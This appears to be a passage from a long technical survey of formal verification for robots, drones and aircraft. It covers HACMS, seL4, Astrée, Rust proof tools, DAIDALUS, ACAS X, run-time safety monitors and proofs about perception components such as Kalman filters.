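The US defence research agency DARPA wanted memory safety for a different reason. Many attacks on computers exploit memory errors. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes DARPA's response, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems project. The project began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter. The attackers took control of the quadcopter in flight.

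Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new software in Ivory, a language from Galois that produces memory-safe C. Ivory deliberately leaves out the features that would let a programmer write anything else, so nobody had to prove each array access separately. The team proved three properties of the whole system:

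- It is memory-safe.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually affects the motor controller.

The attackers had another six weeks, with all the source code and documents, and could not break in by radio.

In the next phase, the researchers added a camera application running on Linux to represent the unverified software that real vehicles carry. They isolated it with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose central functions have a full proof of correctness. This time the attackers started with administrator access to the camera's partition. They destroyed the vision application during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

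Boeing engineers applied the same approach to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry people. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight, with a safety pilot aboard, in which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. According to the article, an attacker who controls the camera partition can still send incorrect data to the mission software, which therefore has to check what it receives. Isolation keeps faulty perception software from corrupting the flight code's memory, but it does not make the perception software's output correct.

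The effort required depended heavily on what the researchers wanted to prove. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues estimate that it took two person-years to design and write the kernel and eleven to prove it correct, plus nine to develop the proof tools. The Ivory code took far less effort per line, but according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Ivory alone gives good assurance only that code is free of crashes and similar faults, not that it is functionally correct.

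Accounts of the outcome differ. DARPA states that nobody has hacked the system to this day. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the group that led the attack team, credits the vehicles with unprecedented security against many kinds of attack but reports that vulnerabilities remained. Some involved communications, which the programme had mostly excluded. Others arose because non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

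Draper also found specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary it was meant to stay inside. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software used a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. The attackers' own report suggests that the remaining problems lay largely outside what the proofs covered.

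### Astrée: analysing flight code as written

Rewriting code is not always an option, especially when an aircraft maker has already tested it. Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, checks existing C code by abstract interpretation, which works with descriptions of values, such as ranges. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, published by the school, reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software. The analysis of 132,000 lines took an hour and twenty minutes.

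The disadvantage is false alarms, which occur when a description includes values that the program can never produce. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, describes how Airbus dealt with them. The program had about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables, and each analysis took six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the tool's settings reduced these to 327. An engineer then had to trace each remaining alarm back through the code.

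Many alarms came from one function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. Each entry is larger than the one before, so the difference is never zero. Astrée's description of the possible positions did not record that the two entries were neighbours, so it included cases in which both were the same entry. Souyris and Delmas added an instruction to analyse each position separately. This removed the alarms in that function and many that depended on them, leaving 11. One of these was genuine, because the code converted a large number and the C standard leaves the result of that conversion up to the compiler. Souyris and Delmas eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

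Astrée succeeded partly because flight-control code has a regular structure. Its tasks follow a fixed schedule, its loops are short, and it uses neither recursion nor memory allocation during flight. Much robot software, like SND before its translation, runs several threads at once. According to the French research agency ANR, a successor called AstréeA targets concurrent avionics software. After four years of development, it could analyse all 1.6 million lines of an Airbus program, but with many alarms.

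A study of spacecraft software comes closer to robotics. In *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*, Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues (2009) applied Astrée to a C version of the safety software for the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft. They found incorrect array accesses, faulty protections against numerical errors and bad memory copies, though the developers had not written this version to their usual flight standard. Astrée analyzed 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes and 6,000 lines of navigation code in less than two.

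To reach zero alarms, Bouissou and colleagues had to supply facts that Astrée accepted without checking. They identify Kalman filters as an area where the tool needed more precision. A Kalman filter estimates quantities such as position by combining sensor readings with a prediction of the vehicle's motion, so it belongs to perception. The difficulty was in showing that the filter's arithmetic cannot fail, before any attempt to show that its estimates are accurate.

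### Rust and nano-ros

Rust is a general-purpose language that brings some of Ivory's guarantees to a much wider group of programmers. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data, and rejects code that uses data after releasing it or lets two threads change the same data without coordination. The compiler often cannot predict array indices, so the program checks them as it runs and normally stops with an error, called a panic, if one is out of range.

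If a Rust version of the nearest-obstacle function received only 300 readings, it would therefore panic instead of reading past the end of the array. Panicking is memory-safe, but a drone whose flight software stops in mid-air may still fall. Proving that the code never panics takes a separate tool.

*Veloxity* (2026) presents drone firmware written in Rust and notes that the language has only recently begun to appear in drone software. According to the Rust Project's *Safety-Critical Rust*, companies already ship Rust products certified to SIL 2 and ASIL B, each the second-lowest of four levels on the main industrial and automotive safety scales, respectively. For higher levels, they still need better test-coverage tools and clearer rules for `unsafe` code, which lets a programmer bypass some of the compiler's protections.

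Sonair is working towards SIL 2 certification for its ultrasonic sensor, which detects people and obstacles around robots. Ferrous Systems' *Delivering safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensing with Rust and Ferrocene* (2026), a case study by Sonair's compiler supplier, reports that all the sensor's safety-critical functions are in Rust. According to the case study, perception based on cameras and AI has no clear path to such certification.

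Developers can also combine Rust with proof tools, as in nano-ros, a ROS library written in Rust. Its *Formal Verification* describes 160 small programs, called harnesses, that each run part of the library under Kani, a bounded model checker that looks for memory errors, integer overflow and panics. A full run takes about three minutes.

The developers use Verus, a deductive tool similar in approach to GNATprove, for properties that should hold beyond any fixed bound. They list 102 verified properties of scheduling, time arithmetic and message encoding. One group of these properties ensures that encoding and then decoding a message leaves it unchanged. If the message is a laser scan, the receiving program gets the numbers the sensor driver sent, whether or not they measure the room accurately.

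Some of the 102 properties are stronger evidence than others about the code that runs on a robot. In the strongest proofs, Verus relies on a short contract for a library function, and a person has to confirm that the function meets it. Other proofs use a simplified copy of a data structure, which the developers write and compare with the original by hand. The weakest proofs establish arithmetic facts that have no formal connection to the code.

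*Kani* (2026) gives a rough comparison of the effort that Verus and Kani require. Published case studies with Verus needed 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code, about five to one. In a Kani study of a 9,500-line library for dates and times, the developers wrote 153 harnesses and 125 annotations. Kani needs no annotations to check for panics, but it can express fewer properties than Verus. AI models that write proofs could reduce the work needed with both tools.

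### Current autopilots and driving software

The programs that fly most open-source drones are far larger than anything Trojanek and Eder attempted. *Avis* (2021) reported that ArduPilot, the source of the HACMS quadcopter's original software, had more than 700,000 lines of code, and that its rival PX4 had more than six million. NASA's Mars rovers run on a few million lines of C. AdaCore notes that NASA used four static analysers on that code, along with coding rules and model checking, and still did not claim it was free of run-time errors.

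Recent verification work on these large systems tends to focus on single components. *DesCert* (2022) covers ArduPilot's Advanced Fail Safe, a monitor that starts a recovery action if the aircraft goes outside its set limits. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) covers one controller in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars.

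Ordinary run-time errors also remain in such software. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used automatic scanners on Autoware and on Apollo, another open-source driving system, and reported six of the most convincing findings to the developers. Autoware's team confirmed and fixed two integer overflows within a month. The scanners may have missed others, whereas a completed proof of run-time safety would have ruled out all such overflows.

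### A safe program can still hit the wall

If a programmer reversed the sign of the turning speed in SND, the robot would turn towards obstacles instead of away from them. Every array index would stay the same and every loop would still end. If the limits for left and right turns are equal, the turning speed would also stay within its range. The run-time safety proof would then still succeed, even though the robot would drive into obstacles.

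The ground vehicle in HACMS came close to this, since its code could run without a memory error and still brake too late. Souyris and Delmas write of their own results that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Only failure records can show how many real accidents and breakdowns such proofs would prevent. Ruling out the reversed sign requires a specification of which way the robot should turn for each arrangement of obstacles. A proof that the code meets this specification has to take the obstacles' positions from the sensors.

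## Functional proofs for planning and control that trust the sensors

Proofs that involve obstacle positions usually assume that the positions reported by perception are true. Functional correctness then becomes an ordinary property of a program's inputs and outputs, and engineers have proved it for a small rover, aircraft and ground vehicles.

### The rover that "cannot crash"

AdaCore built a small Mars rover to demonstrate SPARK at trade shows. Its only sensor is a sonar on a rotating mast. The code had already reached silver level when Tony Aiello, a product manager at the company, added a gold-level property called `Cannot_Crash`, which AdaCore's *Let’s Write a Safety Monitor for a Mars Rover!* (2025) describes:

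If the last sonar reading is below 20 units and the steering is straight, then the power to each motor is zero or negative.

The property concerns only values inside the program. It means that the software never orders the rover straight ahead when the last sonar reading was too low. Aiello admits that the property's name is a little cheeky. An obstacle could still roll into the rover's path, the motors could stick at full power, or the sonar could miss something.

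Even this limited proof exposed a flaw in the remote-control mode. The program sent new settings to the motors only when the operator's command changed, and the stored command started as "none". If the operator pressed nothing at first, the program detected no change and the rover kept doing whatever it had been doing. The demonstration was safe because the autonomous mode always stopped the motors before handing over. But nobody had written that requirement down, and an engineer who reused the module elsewhere could have sent a rover into a wall. Aiello fixed the flaw by setting the stored command to a special invalid value at the start, so that the first real command always counts as a change.

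AdaCore's *Revisiting the Mars Rover Safety Monitor* (2025) explains why the proof of the rover's autonomous mode was unsatisfactory. The code asserted `Cannot_Crash` only after the rover had driven forward until an obstacle came near and then looked for a new direction. SPARK had therefore proved nothing about the moment when the forward drive ended. The assertion was also easy to satisfy after the search for a new direction, because the direction-finding routine never left the rover driving straight ahead, and `Cannot_Crash` holds automatically when the rover is turning or stationary.

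The missing fact was physical. The program ended the forward drive when a reading fell below 40 units, well above the safety threshold of 20, but nothing in the code ruled out a fall from 41 to 19 between two readings. Aiello supplied a model of the rover's movement:

new distance ≥ last distance − maximum speed × time between readings.

The first guess for the rover's top speed was 0.5 units per millisecond, so it could cover at most 20 units in the 40 milliseconds between readings. If the last reading was at least 40, the next is at least 20. The loop invariant therefore has to be "at least 40", because "at least 20" would guarantee only that the next reading is at least 0. The rover's measured speed was only 0.012 units per millisecond, and the final code uses 0.015. Aiello also changed the direction-finding routine, which could turn the rover around inside a small box and let it drive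 off without checking the way ahead. The routine now keeps searching until the sonar reads at least 40 straight ahead.

SPARK accepts the movement model without proving it. AdaCore lists two further assumptions, that the sonar measures along the direction of travel and that no more than 40 milliseconds pass between readings. The first is doubtful because the program swings the mast from side to side during the forward drive, so a reading could drop from 100 to 19 just because the sonar has turned towards a nearer object. The model also assumes that obstacles stay still.

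AdaCore's sequel, *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), equipped a simulated version of the rover with wheel counters, satellite positioning and a gyroscope, and used a Kalman filter to combine their readings. An AI agent proved the filter free of run-time errors. Aiello then wanted to prove that the filter's numbers stay in a safe range through 13 successive predictions, after which a satellite fix pulls them back. The argument works for real numbers, but he could not make it work for floating-point ones, so he used run-time checks instead, which switch off the navigation mode if the numbers leave the range. He concedes that a pen-and-paper proof from control theory might have suited the problem better. Even the proof he wanted would not have shown that the filter's estimate is close to the rover's true position.

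### Keeping aircraft apart

NASA's DAIDALUS software helps the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft stay away from other traffic. It works out which headings, speeds and climb rates would bring the aircraft too close. In *DAIDALUS*, Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues describe proving its algorithms functionally correct in PVS, an interactive theorem prover. According to NASA, the software is now part of DO-365, the performance standard for such systems.

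The specification starts from an exact definition of "too close". Let *s* be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other and *v* their relative horizontal velocity. With the default settings, two aircraft are in violation when both of these conditions hold:

- They are within 4,000 feet horizontally, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet and *τ* is between 0 and 35 seconds, where *τ* = (4,000² − |*s*|²) / (*s*·*v*).
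- Their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet.

The quantity *τ* roughly measures the time left before the aircraft come within 4,000 feet of each other. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second, *τ* is 36.8 seconds when they are 30,000 feet apart, and there is no violation. Two seconds later they are 28,400 feet apart, *τ* is 34.8 seconds, and there is a violation.

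Suppose both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft's reported altitude is 500 feet too high. The altitude condition is false, so the function returns "no violation" right up to the collision. This output is correct under the theorems, because they concern the positions and velocities that the software receives. The predictions also assume that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity.

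Formal proof was useful here before anyone relied on the software. NASA researchers proposed properties that any sensible definition of "too close" should have, and these helped eliminate two of three candidate definitions. One property was that two aircraft flying straight should be "too close" for at most one period, since otherwise an alert could stop and start again during a single pass.

Later work divides the problem the same way. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verified monitor for such violations, which again needs the aircraft's relative positions and velocities. In *GURU* (2026), DAIDALUS guides a simulated aircraft around falling fragments, and the surrounding software must represent the fragments and predict their paths. The main exception is an update that Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe in *Sensor Uncertainty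 Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*. It distinguishes reported positions from actual ones and belongs with the proofs that allow for perception error.

ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, acts later in an encounter, as a last resort. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, choosing among 16 instructions using a precomputed table of scores. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) report in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the core of the table has 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, so a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases. Researchers have instead proved which instructions are safe in which situations. An instruction from the table is then safe if following it keeps the aircraft inside a region proved safe.

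A simplified calculation shows what such a region looks like. The system aims to prevent aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are closing at 800 feet per second, and the system orders one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while the other stays level. The specification allows the pilot five seconds to respond and assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The climbing aircraft then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61. So the order is safe if the aircraft are at least about 9,000 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

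The real proofs cover every combination of speeds, distances and instructions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the researchers defined the safe region in two ways. One version states directly that the aircraft stay far enough apart at every future moment. It is easy to understand and reason about but slow to check. The other splits the situation into cases that an aircraft's computer can evaluate quickly. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and offers a way to generate the quick version automatically.

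Earlier ACAS X proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit. They proved that, under stated conditions, the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof needs some limit because no strategy works against an aircraft that can always out-turn or out-climb the first.

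The game uses the true distance, altitude difference and speeds, whereas ACAS X estimates these from sensors. If its tracker reports 9,500 feet in the example above when the real distance is 8,000, the climb order will appear to be inside the proved region when it is actually outside it.

In 2018, Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a motion planner for road vehicles. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues note that the 2018 work uses a model of vehicle physics close to their own, but covers neither the feedback control that follows the plan nor the correctness of the final implementation. A proof about the planner alone also does not show that the description of the surroundings it works from is accurate.

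### Proving a checker and leaving the planner alone

Planning software changes constantly during development, and repeating a long proof after each change is impractical. The Simplex method, which dates from the 1990s, avoids this by treating the planner or controller as an untrusted source of suggestions. A run-time monitor checks each suggestion against a safety condition. If a suggestion fails the check, a simple fallback such as full braking takes over until the robot is safe again. Engineers then have to prove only that the condition and the fallback are correct, and the planner can be as complicated as they like, even a neural network.

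The simplest example is a robot driving straight towards a point *d* metres away. Let *V* be its top speed and *T* the longest time between two decisions. The controller follows this rule:

```
if d >= T * V: choose any speed v from 0 to V
else: v := 0
```

Between decisions, the robot's motion obeys the differential equation *d*′ = −*v*. A model that combines program steps with differential equations describes a hybrid system. The proof that the robot never passes the point uses *d* ≥ 0 as the invariant. During one cycle the robot travels at most *TV*. If *d* is at least *TV* at the start of the cycle, it is still at least zero at the end, and if *d* is smaller, the robot stands still. With a top speed of half a metre per second and a decision every fifth of a second, the robot has to stop once it is less than ten centimetres from the point.

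The monitor is derived directly from this model. It always accepts a proposed speed of zero, and accepts any other speed up to *V* only if *d* ≥ *TV*. VeriPhy, a toolchain that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues published in 2018, generates such a monitor from a proved model and compiles it to machine code. It also produces a chain of computer-checked proofs that the compiled program, including the monitor, does only what the model allows. These proofs cover the machine's arithmetic, which Trojanek and Eder had to assume was exact.

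VeriPhy's original robot was slow and moved in a straight line with perfect control of its speed. For their 2019 safety net, Bohrer and colleagues modelled a vehicle that accelerates, brakes and follows curves. A separate planner gives it a series of waypoints, each with a curvature and a permitted range of speeds. No vehicle follows a curve exactly, so the model widens each path by a tolerance *ε*.

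On a straight path, the monitor's test for the upper speed limit adds up the distance the vehicle might need. Write *v* for the current speed, *a* for the proposed acceleration, *L* for the speed limit at the waypoint, *B* for the maximum braking and *D* for the distance to the waypoint. If the vehicle would be over the limit at the start or end of the next cycle, the monitor accepts *a* only if

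*vT* + *aT*²/2 + ((*v* + *aT*)² − *L*²)/(2*B*) + *ε* ≤ *D*.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the fraction is the distance needed to brake to the limit after that. For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a waypoint where the limit is 5. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the cycle lasts a tenth of a second, and the tolerance is one metre. The car may hold its speed as long as the waypoint is at least 1 + 7.5 + 1 = 9.5 metres ahead. A similar test covers the lower limit, and on curves the monitor multiplies the driving distance by a factor of up to four.

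Bohrer and colleagues proved two theorems with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The safety theorem guarantees that the vehicle respects the speed limits whenever it is within *ε* of a waypoint, and its proof also shows that the vehicle stays inside the widened path. The liveness theorem guarantees that the vehicle can always reach the waypoint it is heading for, provided it is still moving and has not passed that waypoint. The liveness theorem is needed because a robot that never moves is also safe. The safety proof took 279 human interactions and the liveness proof 589. This work does not have to be repeated for a vehicle with different brakes or a different cycle time, since the theorems hold for all values of those parameters.

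Obstacles do not appear in the theorems. Bohrer and colleagues chose waypoints because a proof of collision avoidance usually needs restrictive assumptions about the number and motion of obstacles. The vehicle avoids collisions only if the planner supplies safe waypoints.

### How often the guarantee applied

The generated program contains two monitors. The controller monitor checks each proposed acceleration before the vehicle carries it out. The plant monitor checks whether the measured motion of the physical system, which control engineers call the "plant", fits the model. If that check fails, the vehicle brakes, but the theorems no longer give their full guarantee because they assume the motion fits the model.

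Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitors, with a tolerance of one metre, on a simulated car in AirSim, whose physics is more detailed than their model's. A "bang-bang" controller steered hard left or hard right, three PD controllers running at different speeds steered in proportion to the car's error, and amateur human drivers provided a baseline. Each cell of the table gives the average speed and the share of plant-monitor checks that failed.

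| Driver | Rectangular course | Tight turns | Large, fast clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.78 m/s, 18.6% | Did not finish |
| PD 1 | 6.32 m/s, 8.23% | 3.95 m/s, 3.95% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD 2 | 7.16 m/s, 8.5% | 4.43 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD 3 | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.69 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.92 m/s, 41.3% | 9.66 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

The PD controllers broke the model's assumptions more often when they drove faster. On the rectangular course, doubling the speed from 6.32 to 12.6 metres per second raised the failure rate from about 8% to 14%. The controller monitor's checks failed much less often, under 5% of the time for every driver on every course.

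The car did not violate the safety property in any of these runs. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is fair for the PD controllers on the two slower courses. On the clover, the plant monitor failed in two-thirds of the checks, so the safe outcome there was due more to the controllers and the fallback than to the theorem. The tests do show that a monitor can detect when the guarantee no longer applies, which an offline proof cannot do.

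All of this assumes perfect sensing. AirSim did not simulate sensor errors, and the published theorems do not include them, although an engineer could enlarge *ε* to allow for a bounded error.

### Monitors for ROS robots

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a safety monitor to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Standard ROS navigation software drives the robot. The safety requirement is that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

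Three small programs implement this:

- A Java routine finds the smallest reading in the laser scan and records the fact "too close" if it is below 0.05 metres.
- A decision program with a single rule responds to "too close" by sending a stop signal and recording "stopped".
- A Python program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero while the stop signal is on.

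For the decision program, a model checker proved that whenever the program has recorded "too close", it eventually records "stopped". The proof uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because the model checker cannot express explicit times. The rule records "stopped" after sending the stop signal, so the proof covers the command but does not show that the wheels stop. Benjumea and colleagues also modeled the Python program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that the model passes on only zero speeds during a stop.

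The Java routine is essentially the nearest-obstacle function from the start of this account, and it has no proof. Benjumea and colleagues left the laser data out of the model checking to concentrate on the robot's decisions. The choice of scanner alone could make the rule fail. The LDS-01, for example, cannot measure distances under 12 centimetres, so it would never give a valid reading below 5 centimetres.

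In laboratory tests, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the monitor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings. They also note that stopping is not always safe, for instance if the robot stops beside a hazard.

A study of robots that grasp space debris shows how much can change between simulation and hardware. A service spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper must find a good place to grip a dead satellite or other object, grasp it and pull it closer without a collision. According to the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the researchers wrote 20 requirements for an existing grasping system, including producing a valid cloud of 3D points from the camera, choosing the best grasping point, touching the object in the right place and applying the right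 force.

The researchers used Dafny for static proofs and ROSMonitoring, which intercepts messages between ROS programs, for run-time checks. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical rig then showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware. Checks on the running machine were needed to expose this difference because a static proof is the same for a simulated gripper and a real one.

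Run-time checks can also test a proof's assumptions. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) used Dafny to prove that a simulated Mars rover classifies a location as fine if wind speed and radiation are both below 5. They then used ROSMonitoring to check during the mission that the incoming wind speed and radiation values satisfied the conditions in the proof, including that neither was negative. These checks would catch an impossible wind speed of −3 but not a gauge stuck at 3.

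Some monitors can intervene as well as observe. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the ROSMonitoring tool to long-running ROS tasks such as driving to a destination. In its simulated example, a mobile robot may drive only while its arm is in a safe position, and may not start a new arm movement while driving. The monitor has to refuse a forbidden task explicitly, because deleting the request would leave the program that sent it waiting for an answer. If the robot has already accepted the task, the monitor has to cancel it. The monitor waits for a verdict on every message it intercepts, which adds delay. With a fixed workload, this delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks.

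### A correct monitor with incorrect data

A monitor that receives wrong data can approve wrong actions. Suppose a robot with a flat laser scan approaches the wall with the overhanging shelf. The planner receives a distance of two metres and proposes to keep driving. The monitor receives the same distance, checks the proposal against a condition proved correct, and accepts it. The robot hits the shelf even though every verified program worked as specified.

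A plant monitor, which checks the robot's measured motion against the model, can catch some sensor faults. If a faulty sensor suddenly shifted the robot's reported position by five metres, the check would fail because no permitted acceleration could produce that jump. But on a straight path, the monitor would miss a constant half-metre error in position, because the reported motion would still match the model.

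One response is to give the monitor its own, simpler sensors. Benjumea and colleagues say that their safety system should ideally have a separate computer and redundant sensors, although in their prototype it shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software. An emergency stop requires much less from perception than driving does. The monitor only has to detect that something is within a certain distance, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bin, and an engineer can specify and test that for a sonar or a bumper. A sonar at shelf height would stop the robot in the example.

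But the extra sensor has to fail in different circumstances from the first. A second laser in the same plane would miss the same shelf. If either sensor can stop the robot, false alarms from either will stop it too. The approach suits machines that have somewhere safe to stop. An aircraft avoiding another has to keep flying, and it needs to know the other's position reasonably accurately to choose between climbing and descending.

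Another reply is to compare the outputs of different perception modules. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes a car that estimates its position and movement from satellite signals, laser scans, cameras and an inertial sensor. These sources have different weaknesses. Tall buildings interfere with satellite positioning, while crowds can confuse a program that estimates the car's movement from successive camera images. If two modules give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong.

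Antonante and colleagues adapt a theory from the 1960s about computers that test each other. Each module tests some of the others by checking whether their outputs agree with its own. Working modules give correct test results, but the results from a faulty one may be right or wrong. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as there are no more than *t* of them. With *n* modules, this requires at least the following:

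- *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other modules test each module.

The first condition ensures that working modules outnumber faulty ones. If two out of four modules were faulty and agreed with each other, the results could show two pairs accusing each other, with no way to tell which pair was right. To see why the second is necessary, take five modules in a ring, each testing only the next. If module 1 alone is faulty, module 5 reports it and the other working modules report no faults, which is enough to identify it. If modules 1 and 2 are both faulty, the only test of module 2 comes from module 1, which is unreliable. Module 2 may also pass module 3 as usual, so the results can be identical to those from a fault in module 1 alone. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two. (A third condition, on how many modules each group tests, completes the theorem.)

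Known algorithms can find the faulty modules fast enough for a moving car, and an engineer can calculate *t* before building anything. This makes redundancy measurable, which most safety arguments about perception do not. But the count is useful only if no more than *t* modules fail together. In the example car, one module compares successive laser scans to estimate movement and another compares the scans with a map to estimate position, so a single faulty laser can mislead both. Likewise, in the shelf example, five different programs that all read the robot's laser scan could test one another perfectly and still wrongly agree that the nearest obstacle is two metres away.

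## Proofs about perception components on their own

Comparing perception modules can show that at least one is wrong, but not that any is right. Some researchers have instead tried to prove properties of a single module. Hand-written geometric software is the best starting point because its designers derived it from equations that a proof can refer to.

### Proofs about Kalman filters

The Kalman filter is the standard example. In a very simple version, a robot stands still and keeps an estimate *x* of its distance to a wall, along with a variance *P*, the expected squared error of that estimate. The sensor then delivers a reading *z*, whose error has variance *R*, and the filter computes:

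```
K := P / (P + R)
x := x + K * (z - x)
P := (1 - K) * P
```

If *P* and *R* are positive, it follows easily that the division is safe and *K* lies between 0 and 1, so the new estimate lies between the old one and the reading.

A stronger theorem concerns accuracy. Suppose that the old estimate and the reading are both right on average, and that their errors are uncorrelated. Then a weight *K* gives an expected squared error of

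(1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*,

which is smallest when *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*). No other weighted average of the two numbers does better. In *Certifying Optimality of State Estimation Programs* (2003), Roşu, Venkatesan and colleagues describe a checker for claims of this kind. An engineer gives it a formal description of the estimation problem and a Kalman filter program with a proof written into its annotations. The checker then determines whether the code correctly implements the filter for that problem.

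Unlike a proof of memory safety, this theorem concerns the true distance, because the squared error compares the estimate with that distance. But the theorem depends on assumptions about the sensor that fail at the wall with the overhanging shelf, where every reading is 40 centimetres too long. Suppose the filter starts with very high uncertainty and is set for a typical sensor error of 10 centimetres. After 100 readings, its calculated typical error will be one centimetre, but its estimate will still be off by 40, even though the code correctly implements the optimal filter. The formula for *P* does not contain *z*, so no reading can increase the filter's calculated uncertainty.

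### Rounding errors

The accuracy theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose *P* starts at 10,000 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 100 metres, and the sensor is accurate to a centimetre, so *R* = 0.0001. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so *P* + *R* rounds to 10,000. *K* becomes exactly 1 and the new *P* exactly 0. At the next reading *K* is 0, and from then on sensor readings no longer change the estimate.

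With exact arithmetic, *P* would have been about 0.0001 and could never have reached zero. Computing the new variance as *PR*/(*P* + *R*) avoids the fault here. A full filter also adds variance between readings to allow for movement, which makes this failure less likely.

One way to deal with rounding is to do the proof first with exact arithmetic, then again with a bound on the rounding error. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) does this to show that the result stays inside a safe region. For a single number, suppose the exact calculation takes every value between −1 and 1 to one between −0.9 and 0.9. If rounding changes the result by at most 0.001, the computed value also stays between −1 and 1. The paper applies the method to controllers, but filters repeat similar calculations.

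Engineers can get the rounding bounds from tools such as VCFloat and PRECiSA instead of working them out by hand. The tools also produce proofs of the bounds that a computer can check. They build on formalisations of floating-point arithmetic in the proof assistants Coq, Isabelle and PVS, according to *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025).

But worst-case bounds can become useless over long runs. *Stochastic Formal Methods* gives the example of a program that adds numbers a thousand times a second, with a rounding error of up to 2⁻²⁵ each time. Over a ten-hour flight, the worst-case total error is about 1. If the errors are independent, the typical total is about 0.0001. The paper therefore proposes proving how likely the error is to stay within an acceptable bound.

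Rounding makes these proofs laborious, and the attempt to prove a bound for the Mars rover's filter failed because of it. But rounding causes little of the difference between an estimate and the real world. A rounding proof compares the computed estimate with the one exact arithmetic would give for the same readings, so it would not reveal the shelf.

### Certifying an answer instead of the code

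Many perception tasks have no formula as simple as the filter's. Suppose a robot has to find the pose of a box, meaning its position and orientation, from a laser scan. Software matches points *a*ᵢ on a model of the box with points *b*ᵢ in the scan, and many of the matches are wrong. A common method looks for the rotation *Q* and shift *t* that minimise the sum, over all matches, of

min(‖*b*ᵢ − *Qa*ᵢ − *t*‖², *c*²).

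A match that is off by more than *c* adds *c*² to the sum, however bad it is, so a few very bad matches cannot move the answer far. But the sum can have many local minima, and an ordinary search may stop at a poor one without any sign that a better answer exists.

Heng Yang, Luca Carlone and their colleagues developed "certifiable" methods to deal with this. Their software also solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, which allows extra candidates that are not real rotations, such as the average of "no turn" and "half a turn". Adding candidates cannot raise the minimum objective value, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the value for every real pose. If a real pose has exactly that value, no better one exists. If a gap remains, the answer has no certificate, although it may still be the best one.

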